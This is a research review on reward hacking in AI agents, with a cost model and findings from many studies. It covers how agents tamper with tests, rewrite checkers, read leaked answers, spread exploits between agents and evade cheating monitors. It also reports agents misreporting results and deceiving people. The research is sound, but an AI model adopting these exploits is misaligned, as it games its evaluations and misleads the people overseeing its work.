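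In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The games were all equally difficult, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would continue on easier ones. If it did, one hard task could lead an agent to cheat on later tasks that it would otherwise have done honestly.

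Skill at the games was a poor predictor of how often a model cheated. Across a larger set of 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the games in which it didn't cheat, the highest rate among 12 models, while Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, at 39.6%. Their average cheating rates were almost identical, at 9.5% and 9.0%.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made honest work easier by supplying more data. Seven agents built models to predict one column of a table from the others and could repeatedly check their score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, an agent could raise that score by looking up closely related rows in the training data instead of learning the general pattern. This failed on held-out data, which had no related rows. The tables had 50 predictive columns, so 100 rows were too few to learn the pattern well. Across all three tasks, the exploit rate fell from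 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000.

The rate didn't fall in one of the lookup tasks, where each row carried an identifier for a person or device that also appeared in the training data. Prasad and colleagues suggest that looking up the identifier remained the easiest way to get a high score at every size. In both lookup tasks, part of each value couldn't be predicted from the 50 columns, so the exploit could also beat the best honest score. The idea of a limit that rises with skill assumes that honest work can score as high as cheating. If it can't, a more skilled agent still has a reason to cheat.

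### When honest success is impossible

A task with no honest solution is beyond every model's ability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, adapted from LiveCodeBench's programming-contest problems and SWE-bench's repairs to real software. In "one-off" tasks, the researchers changed the expected result of one test so that a correct program would fail. In "conflicting" tasks, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

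The choice rule alone implies that every model should always cheat on these tasks. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Honest success was impossible in both sets, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that agents had several tools on SWE-bench and none on LiveCodeBench. Larger projects may also give an agent more plausible excuses. One model wrote code that broke the specification and justified it by claiming that it preserved compatibility with older software.

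More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The third view would predict this general rise, because greater skill can make cheating easier but can't make an impossible task possible. Training may matter as well. In the version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted for peer review, the researchers leave open where the tendency to cheat comes from, but they doubt that model size alone explains it, because different companies' models cheated in different ways.

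Zhong and colleagues found that agents also cheated less when they could end a task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions could have an even larger effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. An agent given a task beyond its ability may therefore report failure instead of cheating if its instructions make failure acceptable.

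The third *BAITBENCH* task supports the same conclusion. Each answer was effectively a coin flip, so no honest method could beat 50% except by luck, but agents cheated in only 16.3% of runs. They could honestly report that they had found no pattern. The 16.3% figure is uncertain because the two AI judges put the rate at 11.7% and 21.0%. Prasad and colleagues also told the judges to count reading the test answers as cheating only if the agent's final solution used them, and agents often read the answers.

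### Signs of trouble before a cheat

An agent usually doesn't know in advance how hard a task is and has to find out by failing. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all tasks give a 90% chance of success per attempt and half give 10%. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the task is probably a hard one, and a second attempt has only an 18% chance. After another failure, the chance is about 11%. The expected effort of honest work therefore rises with each failure, even though the task hasn't changed.

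Thaman's tests can't show this process, but some studies of individual runs can. In Gui's study, agents typically looked for leaked answers after an honest attempt had stalled. Seven of the eight open-weight models tried to cheat on an LLVM repair task whose rewards varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.025), while only two tried to cheat on another LLVM task with a standard deviation of 0.698. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times, with feedback on each failure, the average rate of cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

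In *Breaking Bad* (2026), Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues looked for signs of accumulating failure inside three open models. They had each model write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each group of stories, then subtracted the average for the successful tasks from the average for the failing ones. They call the result "task badness". When they told a model that its repair had failed more and more times, this signal rose until about the tenth failure. Changing the test duration stated in the same message had no comparable effect.

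They then followed the signal in Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on an impossible SWE-bench task, comparing 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the ten turns before the model first changed the tests, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's activity. It rose by only about 0.2% in runs without cheating. By the end of the runs with cheating, the signal had fallen to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task, while in runs without cheating it was still 5.6%.

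Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues artificially changed the signal to test whether it contributes to cheating. Weakening it on one task cut Qwen's cheating from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest repairs for longer. Strengthening the signal on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. When the researchers weakened it twice as much on the first task, cheating stopped, but largely because the model no longer detected its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed just after a message that they had failed.

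These results fit a gradual increase in the chance of cheating better than a sharp threshold. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the signal at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. The signal's natural rise is only about a tenth as large as the artificial change that cut cheating to 39%, so it probably explains only part of the behaviour.

Results for the other models were mixed. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar rise on the impossible coding task. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, though weakening it still reduced cheating. On a business task where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, changing the signal had no effect. The instructions didn't make clear whether copying was allowed, and the researchers suggest that the signal matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

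### Harder work for abler agents

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to. Cheating also accounted for some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

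Cheating can make up a larger share of successes on hard tasks even if agents cheat no more often on them. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 5 of every 100 runs, whatever the difficulty. If it solves 75 of 100 easy tasks honestly, cheating accounts for 5 of its 80 successes, or about 6%. If it solves only 20 of 100 hard tasks honestly, cheating accounts for 5 of 25, or 20%. A person who sees only the successes should therefore trust them less on hard tasks. METR drew its incidents from companies' reports as well as its own tests. This is a good way to learn what agents do, but not how much difficulty affects it.

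If people give more capable agents harder work, the third view predicts that cheating will decline on established benchmarks but persist in practice. A benchmark's tasks become easier for each new model, while the tasks people assign get harder as models improve. Thaman therefore warns evaluators not to assume that a low exploit rate on easy tasks will hold on harder ones.

Cheating could even increase, because the limit *X* + *kD* grows more slowly than skill. With *X* at 2 and *D* at 4, the reference agent works honestly on a task that takes 5 calls, since cheating would take the equivalent of 6 calls. If skill and difficulty both increase fourfold, honest work still takes 5 calls. The exploit now takes half a call on average, which brings the total for cheating to 4.5 with the deterrent, so the agent cheats. This would happen with any exploit that takes the same effort regardless of the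 task's difficulty, as long as the deterrent stays fixed.

The deterrent may also weaken, because cheating is harder to detect in complex work. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to check records of successful runs on their impossible tasks for cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software projects. If the penalty for being caught were equivalent to 10 calls, the expected penalty would be almost 9 calls on the contest problems and about 4 to 6.5 on the projects.

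Other evidence is mostly consistent with this view. SpecBench's worst-case gaps grew with program size, but models in another experiment, Countdown-Code, cheated less on harder problems, as the next section explains.

The evidence that difficulty increases cheating is also stronger than the evidence that skill raises the limit. Thaman gave every model the same tasks, so if skill raises the limit, the more skilled models should have cheated less. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 had the highest success rate but also the highest exploit rate on both versions. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cheated less, as the view predicts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it succeeded less often. These models differed in training as well as skill, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

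A better test would match task difficulty to each model, for example by using tasks it solves honestly half the time, and compare exploit rates between generations. If skill keeps a model honest only on work it finds easy, the exploit rate on matched tasks should stay level or rise slightly, unless developers also strengthen the deterrent.

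## The cost of finding an exploit and reusing it

The choice rule leaves out the effort of finding an exploit. An exploit that takes only two calls can go unused for a long time because the agent hasn't found it. In the ten-game Wordle experiment by Roth and colleagues, a model had to find the hidden answer file only once and could then read it in every later game. Two of the five models never used the file.

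### Spreading the search over many tasks

Let *F* be the discovery cost and *n* the number of tasks on which the agent can then use it. With *X*, *D* and *L* as before, the exploit pays off over the whole set when

*F*/*n* + *X* + *D* < *L*,

which is the same as *n* > *F*/(*L* − *X* − *D*). In the log-task example, each use of the exploit saved 6 calls, or 2 after counting the deterrent. If finding the exploit had taken 60 calls (an invented figure), the agent would have needed more than 30 such tasks to recover the effort. Without the deterrent, it would have needed more than 10.

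This formula supports an argument that the effort per task falls faster for exploits than for honest work. Most honest solutions work for only one task, because a repair for one bug rarely fixes another. But a flaw in a shared grader affects every task that the grader scores. If finding such a flaw takes 60 calls and the exploit is used on 6,000 tasks, the search adds 0.01 calls per task.

An agent that searches for an exploit doesn't know whether one exists. If a 60-call search has a one-in-ten chance of success, finding an exploit takes 600 calls on average, and the agent in the log-task example would have to reuse it on more than 300 tasks to save that many calls. A deliberate search is therefore often not worthwhile. But an agent may come across an exploit during honest work, as o3 did when it listed the contents of its task directory, and then finding it takes almost no extra effort.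 Longer work gives the agent more chances to do so. In SpecBench, Codex came up with its table of stored outputs only after it had written a genuine compiler.

*n* also depends on what the agent remembers. An agent that starts every task from scratch has to find the exploit each time, so *n* is 1. One that remembers its earlier tasks can spread the effort of finding the exploit over a whole session. Training can spread it much further, because the model carries a habit learned in training into every later task.

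Honest skill is reusable too, because the ability to repair bugs is useful on other tasks even if the repair for one bug is not. Suppose developers can spend 600 units of effort on general skill, which reduces honest work to 3 units on each of 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that an exploit takes 60 units to find and 2 to use, that it works on only one grader, and that nothing deters its use.

| Route | Tasks per discovery | Average effort per task |
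|---|---|---|
| General skill | 1,000 | 600/1,000 + 3 = 3.6 |
| Exploits, with 10 graders | 100 | 60/100 + 2 = 2.6 |
| Exploits, with 50 graders | 20 | 60/20 + 2 = 5.0 |

With these invented numbers, cheating takes less effort only if each grader scores at least 38 tasks. The reuse argument therefore weakens as each grader scores fewer tasks, and is weakest when every task has its own grader. The argument also depends on whether knowing one exploit helps a model find the next. If it does, each later exploit takes less than 60 units of effort to find, and using many different graders offers less protection.

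### How models come across exploits in training

In RL, a model makes many attempts at each problem before each update. It only has to produce an exploit by chance often enough for training to strengthen it, so it doesn't need to search for one deliberately.

In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, cheating was rare at first but became common during training. Researchers trained the model on programming problems and told it the name of the function that would run the tests, but not that its own code could replace this function with one that always passed. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its attempts. In every run, cheating overtook honest success within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of new problems.

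Each step used 256 attempts. At the initial rate, the model would have tried the exploit about once every four steps, or roughly 20 times before cheating took over. So it probably found the exploit early, and most of the delay was the time training took to make it common.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this delay in 325 training runs on similar problems, counting the steps until at least half of a model's attempts were exploits. Models that cheated more often at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. Models allowed more attempts at each problem did, which makes sense if the exploit is rare. If 0.09% of attempts are exploits, the chance of finding at least one is 1.4% in 16 attempts and 5.6% in 64. Putting easy problems before hard ones also made models reach that point sooner. With a better order for the same problems, Deng and colleagues could train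 a model for almost twice as long before cheating took over. The time an exploit takes to spread therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the exploit.

How soon a model finds an exploit also depends on how often the exploit appears alongside good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training with rewards biased towards an irrelevant feature of an answer. Models began to exploit some biases at step 68 and others only at step 478. They exploited a bias earlier when the feature it favoured tended to appear in answers that also did the task well. Doing the task honestly gave the model practice at producing the feature, so it needed little further exploration to find the exploit. The paper treats how easily a model finds an exploit as separate from how far the exploit can then raise its score.

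### Making an exploit harder to use

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, varied how much effort an exploit takes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with prompts that gave away the answer. In the easiest version, the model could copy the answer directly. In the harder versions, it had to work the answer out from a hint in one, two or three stages, so that 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3. When the model could copy the answer, it reached a nearly perfect score within a few training steps. Each additional stage slowed its learning, but the model eventually scored close to the maximum in every version.

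A somewhat harder exploit took longer to learn, but the outcome was the same, which fits the choice rule. Even a three-stage calculation is much easier than most competition problems, so *X* stayed below *L* throughout. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the exploit takes nearly as much effort as the problem.

The paper's main purpose was to detect cheating by measuring effort, with a method called TRACE. A model that uses a leaked answer may still write a long and plausible solution, so the length of its reasoning is a poor measure of its effort. Wang and colleagues instead cut the reasoning short at various points, force the model to answer and record how often the answer earns the reward. They plot this success rate against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and use the area under the curve as the score. If a model always fails with less than 80% of its reasoning and always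 succeeds after that, the area is 0.2. If it starts succeeding at 10%, the area is 0.9, which suggests that the answer didn't come from its written reasoning.

TRACE supports the assumption that exploits take less effort to carry out, since the scores rose sharply once the models began to cheat. It doesn't measure the effort needed to find them. An easy problem can also produce a high score, because an honest model may reach the answer before it finishes explaining it.

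The harder hints also made cheating easier to detect. A large model that read the reasoning could recognise cheating that involved a calculation, because the calculation had to appear there. It often missed cheating when the model being tested copied a direct answer, which could be done without mentioning it. Where developers penalise the cheating they see, models may therefore also be more strongly deterred from exploits that take more effort.

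### Why some models learn slowly or not at all

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to get cheating to emerge. The AI research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, put a hint about the exploit in each problem description, and then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Unless the prompt told the model to look for exploits, cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, if it rose at all. Many of the apparent exploits were honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed.

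One possible explanation is how widely each exploit could be reused. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a single exploit worked on every problem. If EleutherAI's problems were evenly divided, each type of exploit worked on only about 29 of them. But the researchers also tried other mixtures of exploits without success, so reuse can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers suspected that Qwen3 models were slow to carry cheating over from one problem to another, so they trained several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested the models on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B cheated in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally good at finding new exploits, so something other than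 the difficulty of finding them kept Qwen3-32B from using them. The GPT-OSS-20B result also weakens the idea that a model must discover a new exploit for every new grader.

Finding an exploit seems to require some skill. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems scored by pytest, a common program for running tests. The models saw only the problems and were not told about the grader's three known weaknesses. At the end of training, the exploit rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion.

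The smallest model evidently gained little from an exploit that larger models found in the same number of steps. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the optimistic view, in which a weaker model has more reason to cheat because honest work takes it more effort. A weaker model may have more reason to cheat but be unable to find an exploit. If so, greater skill at first increases cheating by helping models find exploits, and can reduce it only later, when they no longer need them.

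Beigi and colleagues also asked the 14-billion-parameter model about a fixed set of solutions at regular intervals during training. At about step 27 it began to judge reliably whether a solution was correct, and at about step 47 whether a limited grader would accept it. From about step 103 it could explain how a bad solution might pass, but it didn't cheat regularly until about step 164. Recognising an exploit in someone else's code is easier than inventing one, which may explain some of the delay between steps 103 and 164. Still, the sequence suggests that finding an exploit involves learning how the grader works, and that a model can explain how cheating would work before it cheats often.

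### Finding the exploit again

If a model has to find an exploit only once, it should be able to start cheating again quickly after it has stopped. Beigi and colleagues tested this with a copy of the model that was already cheating in about 40% of its attempts. They trained it for 80 steps with a complete set of tests that the exploits couldn't fool, and the exploit rate fell to 3%. When they brought back the original grader, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

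The model's starting point of 3% was higher than the untrained model's, which may explain part of the difference. But its ability to explain the exploits had hardly changed during the honest training, so that training seems to have stopped it from using the exploits without removing what it had learned about them. If the first discovery took 164 steps and the second only 22, a developer who has fixed a grader can't assume that the next flaw will take as long to find as the first.

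What the model learned also helped with related exploits. For other copies of the model, the researchers blocked two of the grader's three weaknesses. Within 60 steps, each copy was using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of its attempts. However, the model had already encountered all three weaknesses in this same grader, so the test doesn't show how it would have dealt with an unfamiliar grader.

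### Learning about exploits before training

A model may not need to discover an exploit in RL if earlier training has shown it one. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file for its solution and another with the code that checked it. It could win honestly, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the checker so that any solution passed.

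Only two of eight models learned to cheat from RL alone. For the other six, the researchers first added a fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns by imitating examples. The examples were the nearly 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the checker. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were exploits, which o4-mini had sometimes used when it couldn't find an honest solution. These were enough to change the outcome of RL for several models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hardly cheated at first, but their exploit rates climbed to between 80% and 90% during training. When the researchers removed the exploits from Qwen2.5-7B's examples, its exploit rate stayed near zero.

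The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without them, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which saw them, almost always rewrote the checker. In effect, o4-mini had found the exploit for the other models. But Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and still didn't cheat, so knowing about an exploit wasn't always enough to make a model cheat.

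Cheating rose sharply as honest performance levelled off or fell. A levelling-off fits the choice rule, because further honest gains were getting harder while the exploit stayed easy. A fall is harder to explain this way, because models stopped producing honest solutions they were already able to produce. But an exploit that works on every problem can displace even successful honest work, because it earns the reward more reliably. The timing alone doesn't show whether the end of honest progress caused the cheating or resulted from it.

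Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4% before any of this training. It had to use a different exploit there, copying expected answers from the tests, so a general tendency to cheat had carried over rather than one particular exploit. The models cheated less on a harder set of problems, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate, for example, was 14%, compared with 38% on HumanEval. This runs against the view that cheating rises with difficulty, but it is weak evidence because the two sets differ in other ways and the rates leave out every solution that failed the visible tests.

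Some researchers have deliberately told models about exploits in advance. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this either in the prompt or through documents that the models read in earlier training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues did the same with four open models and three weaknesses in pytest. In the version with documents, the RL prompt didn't mention cheating. All four models learned to cheat within 500 steps.

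These experiments can't show how long the models would have taken to find the exploits unaided. Advance knowledge isn't always necessary, since Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model found the same kinds of exploit without any documents. But supplying it is somewhat realistic, because models normally read a great deal about testing software before RL begins. The more a model knows about how programs run and report their results, the less it has to discover about a grader. The same knowledge is useful for honest programming, so developers can't easily remove it.

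### When one agent finds an exploit for the rest

When agents share their work, only one of them has to find an exploit for the others to use it without searching. If each of 256 agents has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Seeing an exploit in another agent's work may also suggest that cheating is acceptable. In the choice rule, learning the method lowers *F* and a sense of permission lowers *D*.

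Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to separate finding an exploit from reusing it in 17 experiments. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test, and the instructions forbade cheating. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, and the record usually marked each piece as accepted or rejected. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents cheated when the record contained an accepted exploit, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

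Two smaller comparisons show what the method and the permission did separately.

| What the agent saw | Cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A working exploit, with no author or approval | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 working alone |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but no exploit | 30 of 68 | 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no statement |

The statement contained no information about how to cheat, but it had a larger effect than the exploit. The comparison is imperfect because the agents who saw the statement worked alone, while their comparison group worked in teams. The approval of a colleague's exploit didn't always matter. In the experiment with the unattributed exploit, saying it came from an accepted colleague made no difference.

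Approval did matter when Vaid kept the exploit the same and changed only its label. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author. The remaining 68% suggests that seeing the method had its own effect, or that agents gave the penalty little weight. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

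The exploit in these tasks was easy to find. An agent could read the faulty test and pass it by writing in the expected answer, and the agents who copied the idea in the first experiment all wrote their own code. Honest success was impossible, so the exploit couldn't have become attractive by saving a little effort. Most of the effect therefore probably came from a weaker deterrent. Claude Opus 5.5's behavior supports this reading. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted exploit, so it had an explanation of the problem and a method for cheating, but it never cheated.

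An agent can also learn from a shared record how hard honest work is, without first failing at it itself. Vaid showed some agents the code of six honest colleagues who had all failed the faulty test. The record contained no exploit and no sign that cheating was acceptable, but 14% of these agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

Whether cheating carried over to new problems depended on what the agents remembered. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted exploit cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem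 cheated. A reusable exploit would probably have spread further, but these exploits were answers to particular faulty tests, so each new problem needed a new one.

### Spread between different models

Hu and colleagues studied exploits that worked on many problems. They showed 14 other models code from two models that had learned to cheat, always using code from different tasks. One of the two models mainly added a pytest settings file that reported failed tests as passed. The other mainly ended the test program early with a signal indicating success.

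The settings file exploit spread much more widely than the early exit. When shown ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, compared with 19% and 15% for the early exit. Neither exploit takes much code. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the settings file looks like a normal part of a project, while an early exit has no obvious connection with the task. This explanation is about how legitimate the exploit looks, not how much effort it takes.

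Some models ignored the exploits in other agents' code but followed them in a written plan. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied the settings file from code, but it cheated on 16% of problems in a single attempt when the same source acted as a planner, so it had the skill to carry out an exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse and cheated on only 6% of problems under the plans. A plan is closer to an instruction than another agent's code is, so Llama may have treated the plan as permission to cheat, but this can't explain Claude's result.

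The same paper contains a simple model of when an exploit spreads along a chain of agents. Each agent sees *k* passing solutions from the one before. Suppose that a small share *x* of these are exploits, so the chance that an agent sees one is about *kx*. If it then cheats successfully with probability *θ*, exploits make up about *kxθ* of its attempts. Honest solutions that pass make up a share *u*. The share of exploits among its passing solutions is then about *kθx*/*u*, which means that each link in the chain multiplies the share by

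*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Cheating spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.63 for agents that solve 80% of tasks honestly and 2 for agents that solve 25%. Honest skill slows the spread because more of the examples are genuine solutions. But if skill also makes the agent better at recognising and adapting exploits, and so raises the chance of copying, *θ*, by the same proportion as the honest success rate, *u*, *R* doesn't change.

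The experimental results are consistent with the model on difficulty. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits, but on tasks that an agent solved at most half the time, cheating often continued after the original source had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early exit became more common from one agent to the next. Code comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive, so later agents received both the method and a justification for using it.

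Even models that rarely copied an exploit at first became more likely to do so after failing. GPT-5.5 used the settings file in less than 1% of its first attempts. When a first attempt failed and the model could revise its work, it cheated in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on how many examples it had seen. It had information about the exploit from the start, so a new discovery can't explain the later cheating. The failed honest attempt made further honest work look harder.

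The models ranked differently in the two studies. In Vaid's, OpenAI's models often copied exploits and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues', GPT-5.5 rarely copied them at first and Claude Opus 4.7 copied them very often. The studies used different model versions, but also different exploits. Vaid's agents had to break a rule in their own instructions, while the settings file in Hu and colleagues' study could pass for ordinary preparation. A model may be strongly deterred from an act if it recognises it as cheating, and hardly deterred otherwise.

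It is also unclear how much sharing exploits adds to cheating outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unlikely to have given them the idea. It may have saved them the effort of finding particular exploits, or helped them justify what they were already doing.

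## How far cost explains cheating and how far training does

All three views compare the effort of honest work with that of cheating, but models that face the same tasks and exploits cheat at very different rates. On Thaman's standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from zero to 13.9%, while success rates were fairly close. If every attempt took the same effort, the least successful model needed only about 16% more effort per success than the most successful. In Cursor's audit, too, GPT-5.5 gained much more from web access than a Claude model with a similar sealed score. Such small differences in effort are unlikely to explain the wide range in cheating, so the models' training probably explains much of it.

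### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same architecture and gave them the same pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by RL alone. Thaman found that V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was similar across the four task families, from 12.1% to 15.8%, so no single kind of task caused the gap.

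The effort that honest work takes can't explain this result, because R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often than V3 and so should have needed slightly less effort per success when working honestly.

The comparison is observational, as Thaman acknowledges, because the two models differ in everything that DeepSeek did after pretraining. RL may have strengthened R1-Zero's tendency to cheat, or V3 may have learned restraint from its training examples that R1-Zero never learned. RL may also have made R1-Zero better at working out how a grader operates, which would lower its discovery cost. V3's few exploits mostly involved leaked information, while R1-Zero more often forged or skipped required steps and tampered with the evaluation. That pattern fits a difference in either discovery cost or restraint.

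Thaman reports a similar pattern at other developers, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's four reasoning models cheated in 6.8% to 11.8% of runs, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o, which had less RL of this kind. For Anthropic, Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated in 3.9% of runs, as the model more dominated by RL, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cheated in none, as the one with broader training. But Sonnet 4.5 is also the newer model. The drop suggests that a developer can train a model out of most cheating, but it is weak evidence about whether RL causes cheating.

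### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing one model before and after RL is more informative. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this for four pairs of open models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first with RL on reasoning problems. The RL-trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

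The eight test settings largely rule out honest effort as an explanation, because honest behaviour in them scores lower than cheating or risks scoring lower. In one, the model must record confirmed sales but has too few valid ones to meet its quota. In another, it answers a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader gives the most points for a particular wrong answer. Choosing the wrong letter takes no more effort than choosing the right one. When no honest route leads to the top score, *L* is infinite for every model, so under the choice rule only the deterrent or the ability to use the exploit can explain a difference between models.

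Greater ability probably explains part of the average 301% increase in cheating in the three coding settings. Before RL, some of the models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated settings, so they couldn't cheat there. The average increase was 43% in the other five settings, which mostly need little skill, so that figure is a better estimate of how much training changed the models' willingness to cheat.

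In this study, the increase from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was 56%, far less than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's study. The tasks differed, but so did the training, since DeepSeek combined RL with imitation of examples for R1. The smallest increase, 32%, came from a pair in which the first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two RL-trained models, so it may have picked up some of their habits along with their skill.

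Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the training data, so they don't know whether the models had earned reward by cheating or whether RL on sound problems has the same effect. Khalifa and colleagues answered part of this question by showing that cheating rewarded in their number game carried over to ordinary programming problems. How much carried over depended on the model. RL raised Qwen3-8B's exploit rate on short Python problems from 3% to 17%, less than half the rate Qwen2.5-7B reached with the same training.

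*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares versions of o3 from different stages of training, using a task where neither following the instructions nor cheating takes any work. The model only had to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn more reward, even though choosing one went against the instructions. A version from late in o3's RL followed the hint more often than an early version did, and more often than the released o3, which had probably received safety training after the late version.

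The researchers then wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late version decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it, although obeying the instructions would have taken almost no effort. So the model put extra effort into cheating to get a reward that honest behaviour wouldn't earn.

### Changing the instructions and nothing else

Instructions, like training, can change a model's behaviour while the honest and cheating routes stay the same. In June 2025, METR tested four instructions on a task that asked an agent to speed up a training script, where the agent could cheat by copying the reference weights. It ran o3 20 times with each instruction and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat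 in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

With so few runs, METR could have missed a moderate effect, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. But misunderstanding the request evidently wasn't why o3 cheated. METR showed o3 a plan that o3 had written for the graphics-processor task and asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

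In a later small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, and clearer instructions didn't help. A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced this to three runs out of ten. The choice rule may explain the difference. An honest script can never run as fast as one that skips training, so a mild deterrent is unlikely to change the agent's choice. Disqualification would take away the score, so the agent has nothing to gain from the exploit if it believes the threat.

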